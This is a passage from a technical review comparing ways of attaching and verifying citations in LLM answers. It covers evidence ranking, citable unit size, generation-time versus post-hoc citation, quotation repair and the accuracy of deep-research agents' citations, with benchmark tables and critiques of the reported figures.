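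Nearly all of the 581 words come from facts the citation fails to support. If the longer citation supported one more fact in every hundred, readers would save an average of about 46 words per fact, more than twice what the short span saves. On-demand localization would save far more reading for an answer without citations. With GPT-4o's spans, a reader would expect to read 38 + 0.349 × 4,637, or about 1,660 words, instead of all 4,637.

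These totals assume that AutoAIS gives the true support rate, that readers always notice when a citation doesn't fully support its claim, and that they then read all of the fallback text. Many readers would stop as soon as they found the evidence, so the real F is smaller.

The result also depends on how the fact is judged. With AutoAIS for decontextualized facts, narrowing lowers support by 14.3 points, and the short span saves reading only if F is below about 180 words. With the human verdicts, the two support rates are about 50% and 54%, and the totals with full documents rise to about 2,330 and 2,200 words. The human-judged sample is too small to say which citation is better, but with either one a careful reader would need to go to the documents about half the time.

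### Ranking the evidence so that a reader can stop early

Reading evidence in stages works better than reading a single short span because the reader decides when the evidence is enough. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach by ranking all the candidate sentences, and the reader works down the list until they can accept or reject the claim.

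The ranking also includes evidence against a claim. If the answer gave the wrong year for the reopening of the Harnley footbridge, a good ranking would put B near the top, and the reader would see the mistake. LAQuer, by contrast, prompts GPT-4o to find the text from which the answer was generated, which presupposes that such text exists.

Alt and colleagues measure a ranking by its minimal sufficient rank (MSR), the number of sentences from the top of the list that a reader needs in order to settle the claim. The ideal value (IMSR) is the lowest that any ordering could achieve, or the size of the smallest set of sentences that settles the claim. The score for one claim is

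reciprocal rank = 1 / (MSR − IMSR + 1)

One example is the claim that the album *Telos* was by a band formed in New York City. The first sentence in the list says that *Telos* is an album by the band Forevermore, and the third says that Forevermore formed in Indianapolis. These two sentences are enough to refute the claim, so the ideal is 2. But the reader must also read the second sentence to reach the third, so the MSR is 3 and the score is 1 / (3 − 2 + 1), or 0.5, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking.

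For a single claim, the score converts directly into extra reading. A score of 0.5 means one unnecessary sentence, since 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. This conversion doesn't work for an average over many claims. If one claim has no unnecessary sentences and another has nine, their average score is 0.55, which converts to less than one unnecessary sentence per claim, although the true average is 4.5.

#### Choosing one sentence at a time

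A model can rank all the sentences in a single response (one-shot ranking), or choose one at a time with the sentences already chosen in its prompt (incremental ranking). The difference matters when a claim needs several pieces of evidence. For example, the claim that the Harnley footbridge was closed for about two years needs the closing date from A and the reopening date from B. If the newspaper article also repeats the closing date, a one-shot ranking may put both sentences about the closure at the top because each is clearly relevant. With incremental ranking, a model that has already chosen A should be more likely to choose B next, because B supplies the missing date.

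Alt and colleagues tested both on 1,000 claims from three fact-checking datasets. Claims had an average of 13 to 42 candidate sentences, depending on the dataset. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, overall and by the minimum number of sentences needed to settle the claim.

| Method | All claims | One sentence | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, one-shot | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
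| Embedding similarity, one-shot | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Embedding similarity, incremental | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o, one-shot | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o, incremental | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-235B, one-shot | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-235B, incremental | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

Incremental ranking helped GPT-4o most when a claim needed more than one sentence to support it. The entailment model almost completely failed on such claims. It scores each sentence separately, so a sentence with only half of the evidence gets a low score.

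OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in 2025, scored higher, at 0.88. To save money, Alt and colleagues tested it on only half of the claims. GPT-4o scored 0.83 on that half, so the improvement is 5 points rather than 13. Reasoning didn't always help. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-235B scored 0.63, largely because it often produced a long discussion of the sentences without choosing one.

Even incremental GPT-4o reached the ideal rank for only 63% of the claims. With every method, a reader sometimes had to read ten or more sentences, although a perfect order would never have required more than six. With the LLM rankings, a reader who hadn't found enough evidence in the first six sentences usually had many more to read.

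#### The user study

Five computer science students from the researchers' institution checked 100 claims. Two different students checked each claim, one using sentences ranked incrementally by GPT-4o and the other using sentences selected by LAQuer's GPT-4o method, adapted to return whole sentences. Students using the ranking saw one sentence and could click for the next, while those using the selection saw all the selected sentences at once and could not ask for more.

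| | Ranked sentences | Selected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong decisions | 1% | 3% |
| "Can't decide" | 5% | 23% |
| Average sentences read | 2.48 | 3.85 |
| Claims for which they read more than necessary | 10% | 35% |

The smallest sufficient sets averaged 1.88 sentences, so students using the ranking read only 0.6 sentences more than they had to. They were evidently quite good at recognising when they had read enough.

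The difference in correct decisions is harder to interpret. Of the 20 points, 18 come from students who couldn't decide from the selected sentences and had no way to read further. In a real product, many of them would have opened the document and found the missing sentence, though they would have read more. The difference therefore reflects the ability to keep reading as much as the order of the text. A third group, shown the selected sentences first and then the rest of the source, would have separated the two effects.

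The study had only five participants, all computer science students, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other readers. The claims were also short and came from fact-checking datasets instead of LLM answers. They made sense on their own, so the system could skip the decontextualization that LAQuer needs before it can search.

The study also left out claims that the sources neither support nor refute, for which the minimal sufficient rank is undefined. In an LLM answer, these are claims the model made up that don't contradict anything in the documents. A reader checking such a claim against a ranked list can't tell when to stop, because the next sentence might settle it. The system would have to indicate when further searching is unlikely to help, and Alt and colleagues did not test whether a model can detect this.

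## When a shorter citation is no longer enough evidence

Most of the methods described so far try to shorten citations. Shorter citations help a reader only if the system can pick out the right sentence about as reliably as the right paragraph. Wang and colleagues varied the size of the citable unit and found that models usually scored better on citation quality when they cited blocks of several sentences.

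### Comparing citations with the same amount of text

They cut each source into numbered units of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 consecutive sentences. The model always received the whole document and cited units by number as it wrote, so only the numbering changed. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B (both 2024) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B (2025). They answered the 585 English questions in LongBench-Cite and produced 60,976 statements across all settings.

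A simple comparison of how well citations support a statement would favour large units. Suppose the statement "It reopened in 2021 and now carries about 3,000 people a day" needs both sentence 34 and sentence 41 of the source for full support. A model that cites only sentence 34 supports half of the statement. If the units have 16 sentences, the unit containing sentence 34 runs from sentence 33 to 48, so it happens to include sentence 41 as well. The larger citation gives full support only because it has sixteen times as many sentences.

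Wang and colleagues compared unit sizes only within bands of citation volume, such as 8 to 15 or 16 to 31 cited sentences. In the second band, one 16-sentence unit is compared with eight or more two-sentence units. They left out statements that cited no sentences or at least 64. They also left out statements that cited exactly one sentence, because larger units can't produce such a short citation. This left 47,297 statements. The main comparison therefore excludes citations of a single well-chosen sentence, which sentence-level citation is supposed to provide.

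### Larger units scored better

For each of the four models, Wang and colleagues looked for the best unit size in four bands, from 4–7 sentences up to 32–63. The smallest available size never had the highest citation F1 in any of the 16 combinations of model and band. The best size was four or eight sentences in 12 combinations, and 16 or 32 in the other four.

These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, which also include a band of two to three sentences:

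| Sentences cited per statement | Smallest unit compared | F1 | Best unit | F1 | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 1 sentence | 50.6 | 2 sentences | 58.8 | 16.2% |
| 4–7 | 1 sentence | 50.7 | 4 sentences | 68.7 | 35.5% |
| 8–15 | 1 sentence | 37.2 | 8 sentences | 66.7 | 79.3% |
| 16–31 | 2 sentences | 39.8 | 4 sentences | 67.7 | 70.1% |
| 32–63 | 4 sentences | 49.5 | 32 sentences | 68.8 | 39.0% |

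Across the 16 combinations, the best unit size had an F1 2% to 97% higher than the smallest, with a median of 40%. Wang and colleagues describe this gap as the loss from citing single sentences. But models rarely cited more than 15 single sentences, so the smallest units in the upper two bands had two or four sentences. The 2% and 97% gains both come from comparisons with two-sentence units. In the eight combinations that include single sentences, the gain was 22% to 80%, with a median of 50%.

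The result is unlikely to be luck, though the reported p-value of about 0.003% is too low. The calculation assumes a 50% chance that the best size in each combination isn't the smallest. But each combination had three or four sizes, so the best would usually not be the smallest even if size made no difference. This would happen in all sixteen combinations about 0.6% of the time, if they were independent.

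The preference for four to eight sentences is also partly a result of how the bands are defined, since an eight-sentence unit can't appear among statements that cite four to seven sentences. In the lower two bands, the largest possible size was best in seven of eight cases. The upper two bands allow units of up to 16 or 32 sentences, but a smaller size was best in six of eight cases.

Answer correctness changed little, by −2.3% to +4.4%, when each model switched from single-sentence units to the unit size that gave it the best citations overall.

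The unit size also affected which model scored highest. Among statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest F1 of the four models when units were two sentences long and the highest when they were 16 sentences long. Benchmarks that use different unit sizes could therefore rank the same models differently.

The best size depended on the task as well. This table shows F1 for Llama 3.3 70B in the same band:

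| Task | 2-sentence units | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions (HotpotQA) | 31.5 | 60.2 | 56.5 | 45.9 |
| Real user queries (LongBench-Chat) | 12.9 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 44.3 |
| Summaries of government reports (GovReport) | 65.3 | 82.6 | 87.9 | 90.1 |
| Questions about one document (MultiFieldQA) | 49.4 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 82.1 |

Answering a multi-hop question requires facts from different places, and four-sentence units can hold each fact with a little context while leaving out the text between them. A sentence in a summary often condenses one long passage, which a large unit keeps together. When Llama 3.3 70B cited only four to seven sentences on HotpotQA, single-sentence units had the highest F1, at 52.4 compared with 51.6 for four-sentence units.

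Wang and colleagues also used half of the questions to choose one unit size per task, then tested it on the other half. F1 was 16% to 30% higher than with single sentences. This test included the statements that the main comparison left out, but it didn't control for the amount of text, so larger units again benefited from containing more of it.

### Near-misses and dilution

Wang and colleagues propose one cause for the low scores of small units and another for the low scores of very large ones.

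When citation units are small, a model often finds the right part of the document but not exactly the right sentences. In one example, a model correctly answers a question about a man called Alberic III, and the evidence is spread over three sentences. With single-sentence units, the model cites the sentence that names him, which doesn't support the answer because it doesn't contain the relationship that the answer states. With larger units, all three sentences are in one unit, so citing the unit that names him does support the answer.

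Single sentences often need help from their neighbours. For *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, annotators marked the ideal citation for 800 answers. One whole sentence was right for only 15% of them. For 35%, part of a sentence was enough. The other 50% needed several pieces of text, either because the sentence with the answer didn't name its subject or because the answer combined several facts. (The researchers chose their examples to cover such cases, so the percentages may be different in ordinary documents.)

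When a citation is missing its subject, they add much less than a paragraph. In the reef example, they cite the words about the reef's UNESCO status and add the nearest earlier clause that names the Great Barrier Reef. The same approach would work for C, by adding "The Harnley bridge reopened in 2021" from B.

Citation recall usually falls when citation units become very large. Wang and colleagues call this dilution and suggest that the irrelevant text in a large unit distracts the model from the evidence. But the model receives the same document whatever the unit size, so larger units don't add irrelevant text to its input.

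The volume bands offer a simpler explanation. In the band of 16 to 31 sentences, a statement can cite only one 16-sentence unit, because two would make 32. The claim that the footbridge was closed for about two years needs both A (sentence 12) and B (sentence 34), and no 16-sentence unit contains both. Four-sentence units can cover both sentences and stay within the band. This would also explain why F1 fell with 16-sentence units on multi-hop questions but kept rising on summaries.

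### How much of the gain comes from the scoring

Precision counts a cited unit as correct if any part of it is relevant, which favours large units. Suppose that a model cites sentences 33 to 48 for the second Harnley statement, and only B and C are relevant. The score then depends on how the software has cut up those 16 sentences:

| Sentences per unit | Units cited | Relevant units | Precision | Recall | F1 |
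|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 | 12.5% | 100% | 22% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 100% | 40% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The reader has the same text to read in every row. LongBench-Cite's original rule is less severe on single sentences because Zhang and colleagues count a range such as [33-48] as one citation, whereas the newer study's formula counts each of the sixteen sentences separately.

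For GPT-OSS-120B, in the band of 16 to 31 sentences, precision rose from 31% with two-sentence units to 85% with 16-sentence units. The scoring rule could account for the whole rise. If 31% of the two-sentence units are relevant and they are scattered at random, a unit made by joining eight of them will contain something relevant about 95% of the time.

A passage can also be relevant to a claim without supporting it. D, for example, says that the council had hoped for 3,000 people a day, which doesn't support the claim about traffic. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) tested whether LLM judges notice such differences, using 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cited the same passage, but one was worded more strongly than the passage justified. When asked only about support, four LLM judges failed to score the more careful claim higher in 47% of pairs. Asking them explicitly about the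 strength of the evidence reduced this to about 25%.

Wang and colleagues answer the objection about precision with their recall results. To measure recall, the judge reads all the cited text together, so how the software divided it doesn't matter. Recall fell in 14 of the 16 combinations when moving to the largest available units, and they argue that a lenient precision rule can't cause that.

This is good evidence that the largest units aren't always best, but it doesn't show that single sentences are worse than paragraphs. The recall figures mostly suggest the opposite. In the eight combinations that include single sentences, recall was highest with single sentences in four, two-sentence units in three, and four-sentence units in one. The low F1 of single sentences therefore comes mostly from precision, which depends directly on unit size.

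They also point out that a model could get perfect precision by citing only the most relevant sentence, yet the models kept adding others. They take this as a sign that models work naturally with longer stretches of text. The result at least shows that these models cite too much when the units are small, which is a problem for readers.

### Other reasons for caution

Statements in the same band may not be equally hard to support. For Llama 3.3 70B, the band of 8 to 15 cited sentences contains 1,077 statements when units are eight sentences long, and each statement cites exactly one unit. When units are single sentences, the band contains only 339 statements, and the model picked at least eight separate sentences for each. It probably did so mainly when the evidence was scattered or hard to find, which would lower F1 whatever the unit size. Wang and colleagues respond that they measure how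 good such citations are when they occur, not how often they occur, but that doesn't remove the difference in difficulty.

The next band is a fairer test. There the model cited about ten two-sentence units or about five four-sentence units, for 225 and 300 statements respectively, and the larger units still had a 70% higher F1. (The precision rule favours the larger units here too.)

The models wrote and cited at the same time, so changing the unit size could also change the statements themselves. A cleaner experiment would keep each answer fixed and add citations afterwards at every unit size. Wang and colleagues leave this for later work.

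The study also used prompted models with no special training in citation. Such training can make a great difference, as it did for LongCite-8B, so the poor results for single sentences may be due more to the lack of training than to the format. The study includes no model from 2026, so it can't show whether today's best models still have the problem.

### Nine sentences for one statement

Statements that cited 8 to 15 single sentences had about nine citations on average, and the judge considered only 30% to 39% of the cited sentences relevant. A reader would have to go through all nine to find about three that help.

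A nine-sentence citation is about 330 tokens long, assuming about 37 tokens per sentence, the average for GPT-4o's snippets in LongCite. That is longer than one eight-sentence unit. The reader may also have to look in several places, because Wang and colleagues describe the sentences as scattered through the document. They don't report how far apart the sentences were, and the format also allows ranges of neighbouring sentences.

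Most sentence-level citations were shorter than this. With single-sentence units, Llama 3.3 70B cited 2 or 3 sentences for 1,253 statements, 4 to 7 for 379, and 8 to 15 for 339.

Wang and colleagues labeled 200 statements themselves. When the cited units were one or two sentences long, they often had to read beyond the citation to judge the claim, but with units of 16 or more sentences, most of the work was finding the relevant part. These are their impressions, as they didn't measure how long readers take to check a citation.

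There is some evidence that showing more text can reduce the total amount a reader has to read. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) estimates reading in the same way as the reading-length formula, with F set to the length of the whole document. An excerpt succeeds if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer from the excerpt as from the whole text. For questions about scientific papers, a search system selected excerpts of different lengths:

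| Length of excerpt (share of the paper) | Excerpts that succeed | Expected reading (share of the paper) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 82% |
| 5% | 46% | 59% |
| 10% | 78% | 32% |

The success rates can be calculated from the other two columns. The longest excerpts also required the least reading in the four other collections. They would save less reading if F were smaller.

### Citing a paragraph and highlighting a sentence

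A system could cite a paragraph and highlight the most relevant sentence in it, rather than choosing between citing sentences and citing paragraphs. The reader would start with the highlight and read the surrounding text if something is missing, which would help with the missing details that Slobodkin and colleagues found next to their selected spans. If the highlight is one sentence off, the right sentence is next to it.

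LongCite's training pipeline already cites a chunk and then picks sentences from it, so a product could keep both and highlight the sentences inside the chunk. The document's own paragraphs would make better chunks than fixed-length blocks. Eight-sentence blocks, for example, would put C (sentence 41) at the start of one block and B, which names the bridge, in the previous one.

The closest test of this design is in *QED* (2020). The researchers showed 354 people a question and a Wikipedia paragraph with a possible answer highlighted, and asked whether the answer was correct. One group saw only the answer highlighted and judged correctly 67.5% of the time. A second group also saw the whole sentence highlighted, and reached 69.7%. A third group also saw which phrases in the question and the paragraph referred to the same thing, and reached 70.2%.

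Highlighting the sentence therefore made little difference to accuracy, and its effect on wrong answers could be due to chance. All three groups tended to trust the system too much, accepting about 71% of the answers even though the researchers had told them that about half were wrong. The researchers made the highlights by hand, so a real system's highlights might help less.

*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) compared a single sentence with the 100-token passage around it, using 75 people for each. Passage readers judged 77.6% of answers correctly and sentence readers 74.7%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In feedback, 40% of passage readers asked for the key parts to be highlighted.

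More recent work also suggests that paragraphs are a workable unit for citations. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people who saw three retrieved paragraphs judged AI answers about as accurately as people who had the full article, and did so faster.

Highlights can also do harm. Ramírez, Baez and Casati found in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* that good highlights made classification easier but not more accurate, and that poor ones could make it less accurate. Mostly bad highlights with a few good ones mixed in slowed people down more than uniformly bad ones. A system that highlights the wrong sentence in the right paragraph could therefore mislead a reader who reads no further.

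None of these experiments compares a sentence alone, a paragraph alone, and a paragraph with the sentence highlighted. QED's raters always had the paragraph, and González and colleagues had no version with highlighting. A study with all three versions would show whether highlighting reduces how much people read without making them miss the surrounding text.

*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents a working interface that combines short and long evidence for answers based on scientific papers. The reader clicks on a sentence, chooses a claim in it, and sees short excerpts that support or contradict the claim. Another click opens the paper at the excerpt, which is highlighted, with other relevant passages in a fainter colour. Fifteen students rewrote claims to match the evidence, using both this interface and a chatbot that answered questions about the same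 papers. Their rewritten claims were better with the interface, but the study tested all the interface's features together, so it can't show how much the highlighting contributed.

The right amount of context also depends on the reader. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* describes a method that removes sentences from a document as long as the model still gives the same answer. Eight people judged the evidence that remained. The model needed an earlier mention of Amazon to identify "we" in a sentence about employing 29,239 people, but the participants didn't. However, when a line from a police report named the reporting officer, they were unsure whether he had used force. Long evidence was hard to follow even when nothing more could be removed, and the participants suggested highlighting the sentences that match each part of the answer. The researchers also suggest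 letting readers expand or shorten the evidence.

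## Citation accuracy when the approaches are compared directly

Changing the size of the citable unit can change a model's citation score by half, so scores from separate papers can't show whether citing while writing is more accurate than citing afterwards. A fair comparison keeps the model, the documents, the unit and the judge the same and changes only the timing. Zhang and colleagues came closest to this while looking for a way to produce LongCite's training data. They had GLM-4 (2024) answer the questions in LongBench-Cite with nine citation methods, and GPT-4o scored all the answers.

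### One model citing at different times

With four of the methods, GLM-4 wrote the answer and its citations together. With the other five, it first answered from the whole document without citing, then added citations to the finished answer in a second pass. Four of these five each match a one-pass method in whether the model cited 128-token chunks or sentences, and in whether it looked for evidence in the whole document or only among about 40 chunks or sentences found by a search.

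| Where GLM-4 looked | Unit | F1, citing while writing | F1, citing afterwards | Tokens per snippet (while writing, afterwards) | Correctness kept when citing while writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | Chunk | 51.6 | 47.3 | 128, 128 | 95% |
| Whole document | Sentence | 65.4 | 57.3 | 169, 147 | 95% |
| Search results | Chunk | 72.5 | 63.8 | 128, 128 | 87% |
| Search results | Sentence | 79.1 | 62.8 | 48, 48 | 79% |

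Citing while writing had a higher F1 in every comparison, by 4 to 16 points. Citing afterwards preserved 100% of the answers' correctness because GLM-4 did not change them.

The method with the largest lead in citation F1 also gave the worst answers. In this method, shown in the last row, the one-pass model was given only the 40 or so sentences that the search had found for the question. That makes an answer easy to cite, but the answer can't include anything the search missed, which may be most of a report. On government reports, the method's citation F1 was 91.1, the highest in the experiment, while the correctness of its summaries fell from 65.9 to 29.0.

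On Chinese web-search questions, citing while writing led by 14 points even though its answers were only as good as those written from the whole document, so worse answers don't explain the whole lead. Part of it may come from the search, because the post-hoc answers drew on the whole document and could contain claims whose evidence was not among the search results.

The ninth method, the pipeline Zhang and colleagues finally chose, cites chunks first and then picks sentences inside them. Its F1 was 65.8, close to the 65.4 for citing sentences from the whole document while writing. Its snippets were about half as long (89 tokens against 169), and answer quality did not drop.

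That tie is an average of very different results. On LongBench-Chat, where the documents average more than 35,000 words (or characters, in Chinese), the pipeline scored 66.1 and citing while writing scored 47.1. On three of the other four groups of questions, all with much shorter documents, citing while writing scored about eight points higher. A search probably helps most when there is a lot of text to search, but LongBench-Chat has only 50 questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

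Small differences in these tables also depend on the judge. Zhang and colleagues had people check 1,064 statements and 909 citations. GPT-4o's verdicts matched theirs 75% of the time on support and 89% on relevance. Verdicts from ALCE's entailment model matched only 65% of the time on support and 47% on relevance. That model's scores also put LongCite-9B above LongCite-8B, while the human and GPT-4o scores both put LongCite-8B ahead.

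GLM-4 is now an old model, but tests of newer models haven't established which approach is more accurate. In the multimodal study by Wan and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on recognition questions when it cited afterwards than when it cited during generation, but lower on reasoning questions.

### Context ablation against a model trained to cite

Chuang and colleagues ran ContextCite on the same benchmark. ContextCite weights each source sentence by its influence on a statement, so they needed a rule for turning weights into citations. They dropped sentences with a weight below 1.5 and merged the remaining neighbouring sentences into passages. They then normalised the scores and kept the highest-scoring passages until these made up 70% of the total, with a limit of four passages.

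| System | Model | Citation F1 | Tokens per snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to cite while writing | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 19.7 | 100 |
| ContextCite, 32 altered sources | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 64.3 | 93 |
| ContextCite, 256 altered sources | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 68.9 | 101 |
| LongCite-8B, citing while writing | Llama 3.1 8B, trained to cite | 73.8 | 84 |

The one-pass system comes out ahead, with shorter citations, but its model had thousands of training examples with citations and ContextCite's had none. The first three rows all use the same model, and there the post-hoc method wins by about 45 to 49 points. For a small model, then, training matters far more than timing. (The systems also cite different answers, because each model wrote its own.)

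LongCite-8B beat ContextCite's better result by five points, about three of which come from HotpotQA, where LongCite-8B scored 64.1 and ContextCite 49.2. HotpotQA's questions are about Wikipedia articles, and ContextCite can miss the evidence for facts that the model remembers from training. On MultiFieldQA, where each question concerns one document, ContextCite was slightly ahead, 81.8 to 79.9.

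Chuang and colleagues also used ContextCite to label 11,000 training examples, then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on them to cite in one pass. The model reached 65.7 with these labels alone and 71.5 after both of SelfCite's improvements. A model can therefore learn from post-hoc citations to produce similar ones as it writes, as the LongCite models had already done with citations from GLM-4.

### Eight methods on four datasets

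*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) made a broader comparison of four generation-time and four post-hoc methods. Each set included a bare prompt, a prompt with retrieved text, a model trained for citation, and a more elaborate method. All but one of the eight used Llama 3.1 8B. The elaborate generation-time method, CoT Citation, retrieves evidence and has the model reason step by step. Its post-hoc counterpart, CEG, retrieves evidence, attaches citations and verifies them over several rounds.

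The datasets were ALCE, LongBench-Cite, REASONS (sentences from scientific papers that need a reference) and FEVER (short factual claims). Not every method ran on every dataset. "Citation correctness" here is an F1 score against a list of reference citations, and coverage is the share of those citations that appear in the response.

| Dataset | Method | Citation correctness, while writing | Citation correctness, afterwards | Coverage, while writing | Coverage, afterwards |
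|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | With retrieval | 31.9 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 62.0 |
| | Elaborate | 20.5 | 42.2 | 37.2 | 74.8 |
| LongBench-Cite | With retrieval | 16.7 | 9.3 | 57.7 | 78.0 |
| | Elaborate | 12.1 | 11.5 | 65.2 | 78.2 |
| REASONS | With retrieval | 28.2 | 27.2 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| | Elaborate | 27.2 | 25.9 | 97.0 | 98.9 |
| FEVER | With retrieval | 76.9 | 67.1 | 70.2 | 75.4 |
| | Elaborate | 93.7 | 76.6 | 27.2 | 74.4 |

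Based on results like these, Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc citation for most high-stakes uses, and generation-time citation where precision matters most, as in strict claim verification. Their main evidence from ALCE is the comparison of the two more elaborate methods, where the post-hoc method had about twice the correctness and coverage of CoT Citation, the generation-time method. But CoT Citation also did worse on ALCE than the plain retrieval prompt, so some of the gap comes from CoT Citation being a weak method. The two retrieval methods are more alike. Of these two, citing while writing had higher correctness on three of the four datasets, and citing afterwards had higher coverage on all four.

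The coverage figures are hard to trust. Take CoT Citation on FEVER. Even with perfect precision, an F1 of 93.7% needs a recall R that satisfies

2R / (1 + R) = 0.937

which gives R = 0.937 / 1.063, or 88%. Saxena and colleagues do report a recall of 88.1% for it. But they define recall as the share of reference citations that the system retrieved, which is nearly the same thing as coverage, and coverage is 27.2%. Elsewhere the mismatch runs the other way. CEG has a recall of 28% and a coverage of 99% on REASONS, and 7% and 78% on LongBench-Cite. Coverage must measure something other than its definition, or some of the numbers are wrong. Either way, it is weak evidence that post-hoc citation finds more of the sources.

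Citations marked incorrect in this study may still support their claims. Saxena and colleagues compared citations with a reference list, which gives no credit for a different passage that supports the claim equally well. LongCite-8B scored 13% on LongBench-Cite by this method, while Zhang and colleagues, who used a judge to check whether the cited text supports the statement, reported an F1 of 72 for the same model.

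The label "post-hoc" is also used loosely in places. The bare post-hoc prompt has the highest citation correctness on ALCE, 88.1%, but it asks for the answer and the citations in a single response, so it doesn't test a separate citation step.

Retrieval affected citation correctness more than the timing of citation did. On FEVER, retrieval raised correctness from 27% to 77% when models cited while writing, and from 21% to 67% when they cited afterwards.

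Two library specialists also rated 100 responses for each combination of method and dataset. They counted a response as correct only if the evidence supported every claim in it, and 78% of post-hoc responses passed, compared with 69% of responses that cited during generation. They found citations that were invented or pointed outside the reference set in 37% of post-hoc responses and 41% of the others. These averages slightly favour post-hoc citation, but they pool good and bad methods. On FEVER, the post-hoc systems also received a fixed claim to cite, while the others had to write their own.

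Saxena and colleagues did not measure citation length. Their results therefore can't show how much a reader would have to read with either approach.

### Quoting while writing, or searching afterwards

A model can cite an exact span by writing out a quotation after each claim. Yeginbergen and colleagues built FullCite to test three ways of doing this. The simplest only instructs the model to quote word for word. The second adds constrained decoding, as GopherCite does.

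In the third version, the model quotes freely and the software corrects quotations that are slightly wrong. It searches the cited document for the passage with the most similar wording and accepts it if the Jaccard similarity is at least 0.7. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If the model quotes the Harnley article as "Counters on the deck now record about 3,000 people per day", ten words out of twelve match, which gives 0.83, and the software substitutes the article's own wording. The shorter quotation "about 3,000 people per day" contains the same wrong word, but only four words out of six match, which gives 0.67, below the threshold.

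This version, which Yeginbergen and colleagues call "posthoc", is generation-time citation with a correction, because the model chooses the document and the quotation while writing. The real post-hoc method in their comparison is generate-then-retrieve, in which Gemma 3 12B writes the answer and a search then finds source sentences for each sentence in it.

The scores below measure how well the cited spans match reference spans. Except for generate-then-retrieve, they are for Qwen3-8B.

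| Method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted quotation | 12.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Constrained quotation | 55.1 | 17.4 | 27.2 |
| Repaired quotation | 61.9 | 24.2 | 28.4 |
| ReClaim | 58.2 | 44.0 | 33.6 |
| Generate-then-retrieve | 75.1 | 16.8 | 32.7 |

Repair helped Qwen greatly on ASQA, which suggests that Qwen often chose the right passage but copied it badly, though the repaired version could also retry up to three times. With both Qwen and Gemma, repair matched the reference spans better than constrained decoding on all three datasets, though sometimes only slightly. On BioASQ, however, Gemma scored lower with repair (20.9) than with only the prompt (28.8).

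Requiring an acceptable quotation also leaves some questions unanswered. On ASQA, all the attempts failed about 40% of the time, and the system then replied that it couldn't answer from the documents.

Searching for support after writing the answer was the most accurate method on ASQA, where searching is easy because each question has only 1.6 documents on average. On BioASQ, which has five per question, it did worse than every method except the bare prompt. ReClaim was well ahead on BioASQ with Qwen but came last with Gemma, so no method was reliably best.

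Yeginbergen and colleagues also measured how similar in meaning each claim was to its evidence. Generate-then-retrieve scored 43 on ASQA, against 52 for repaired quotations from Qwen and 73 for those from Gemma. These scores may overstate the weakness of generate-then-retrieve. Yeginbergen and colleagues warn that a claim and a quotation written together are likely to resemble each other whether or not the source supports the claim. The search also uses the same embedding model that produces the similarity score, so if it finds no closer match, the source probably words the fact differently, and a differently worded sentence can still be good evidence.

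Models that cite while writing also favored earlier documents on BioASQ, citing only the first two of the five in 81.8% of cases. A search that scores each sentence separately should not have this bias.

### Citations in deep-research reports

Unlike the models discussed so far, which were given their documents, a deep-research agent has to find them on the web, and then writes a long report with links in the text. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models as research agents on questions drawn from a set of 130. Software paired each sentence of a report with its links, downloaded the pages and checked whether each link worked. An LLM then judged whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

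| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A cited page nearly always looks right to a reader who follows the link, even when it doesn't support the sentence. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5.

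Citations became less accurate when models were allowed more searches. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages both stayed above 92%. The researchers suggest that the models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine.

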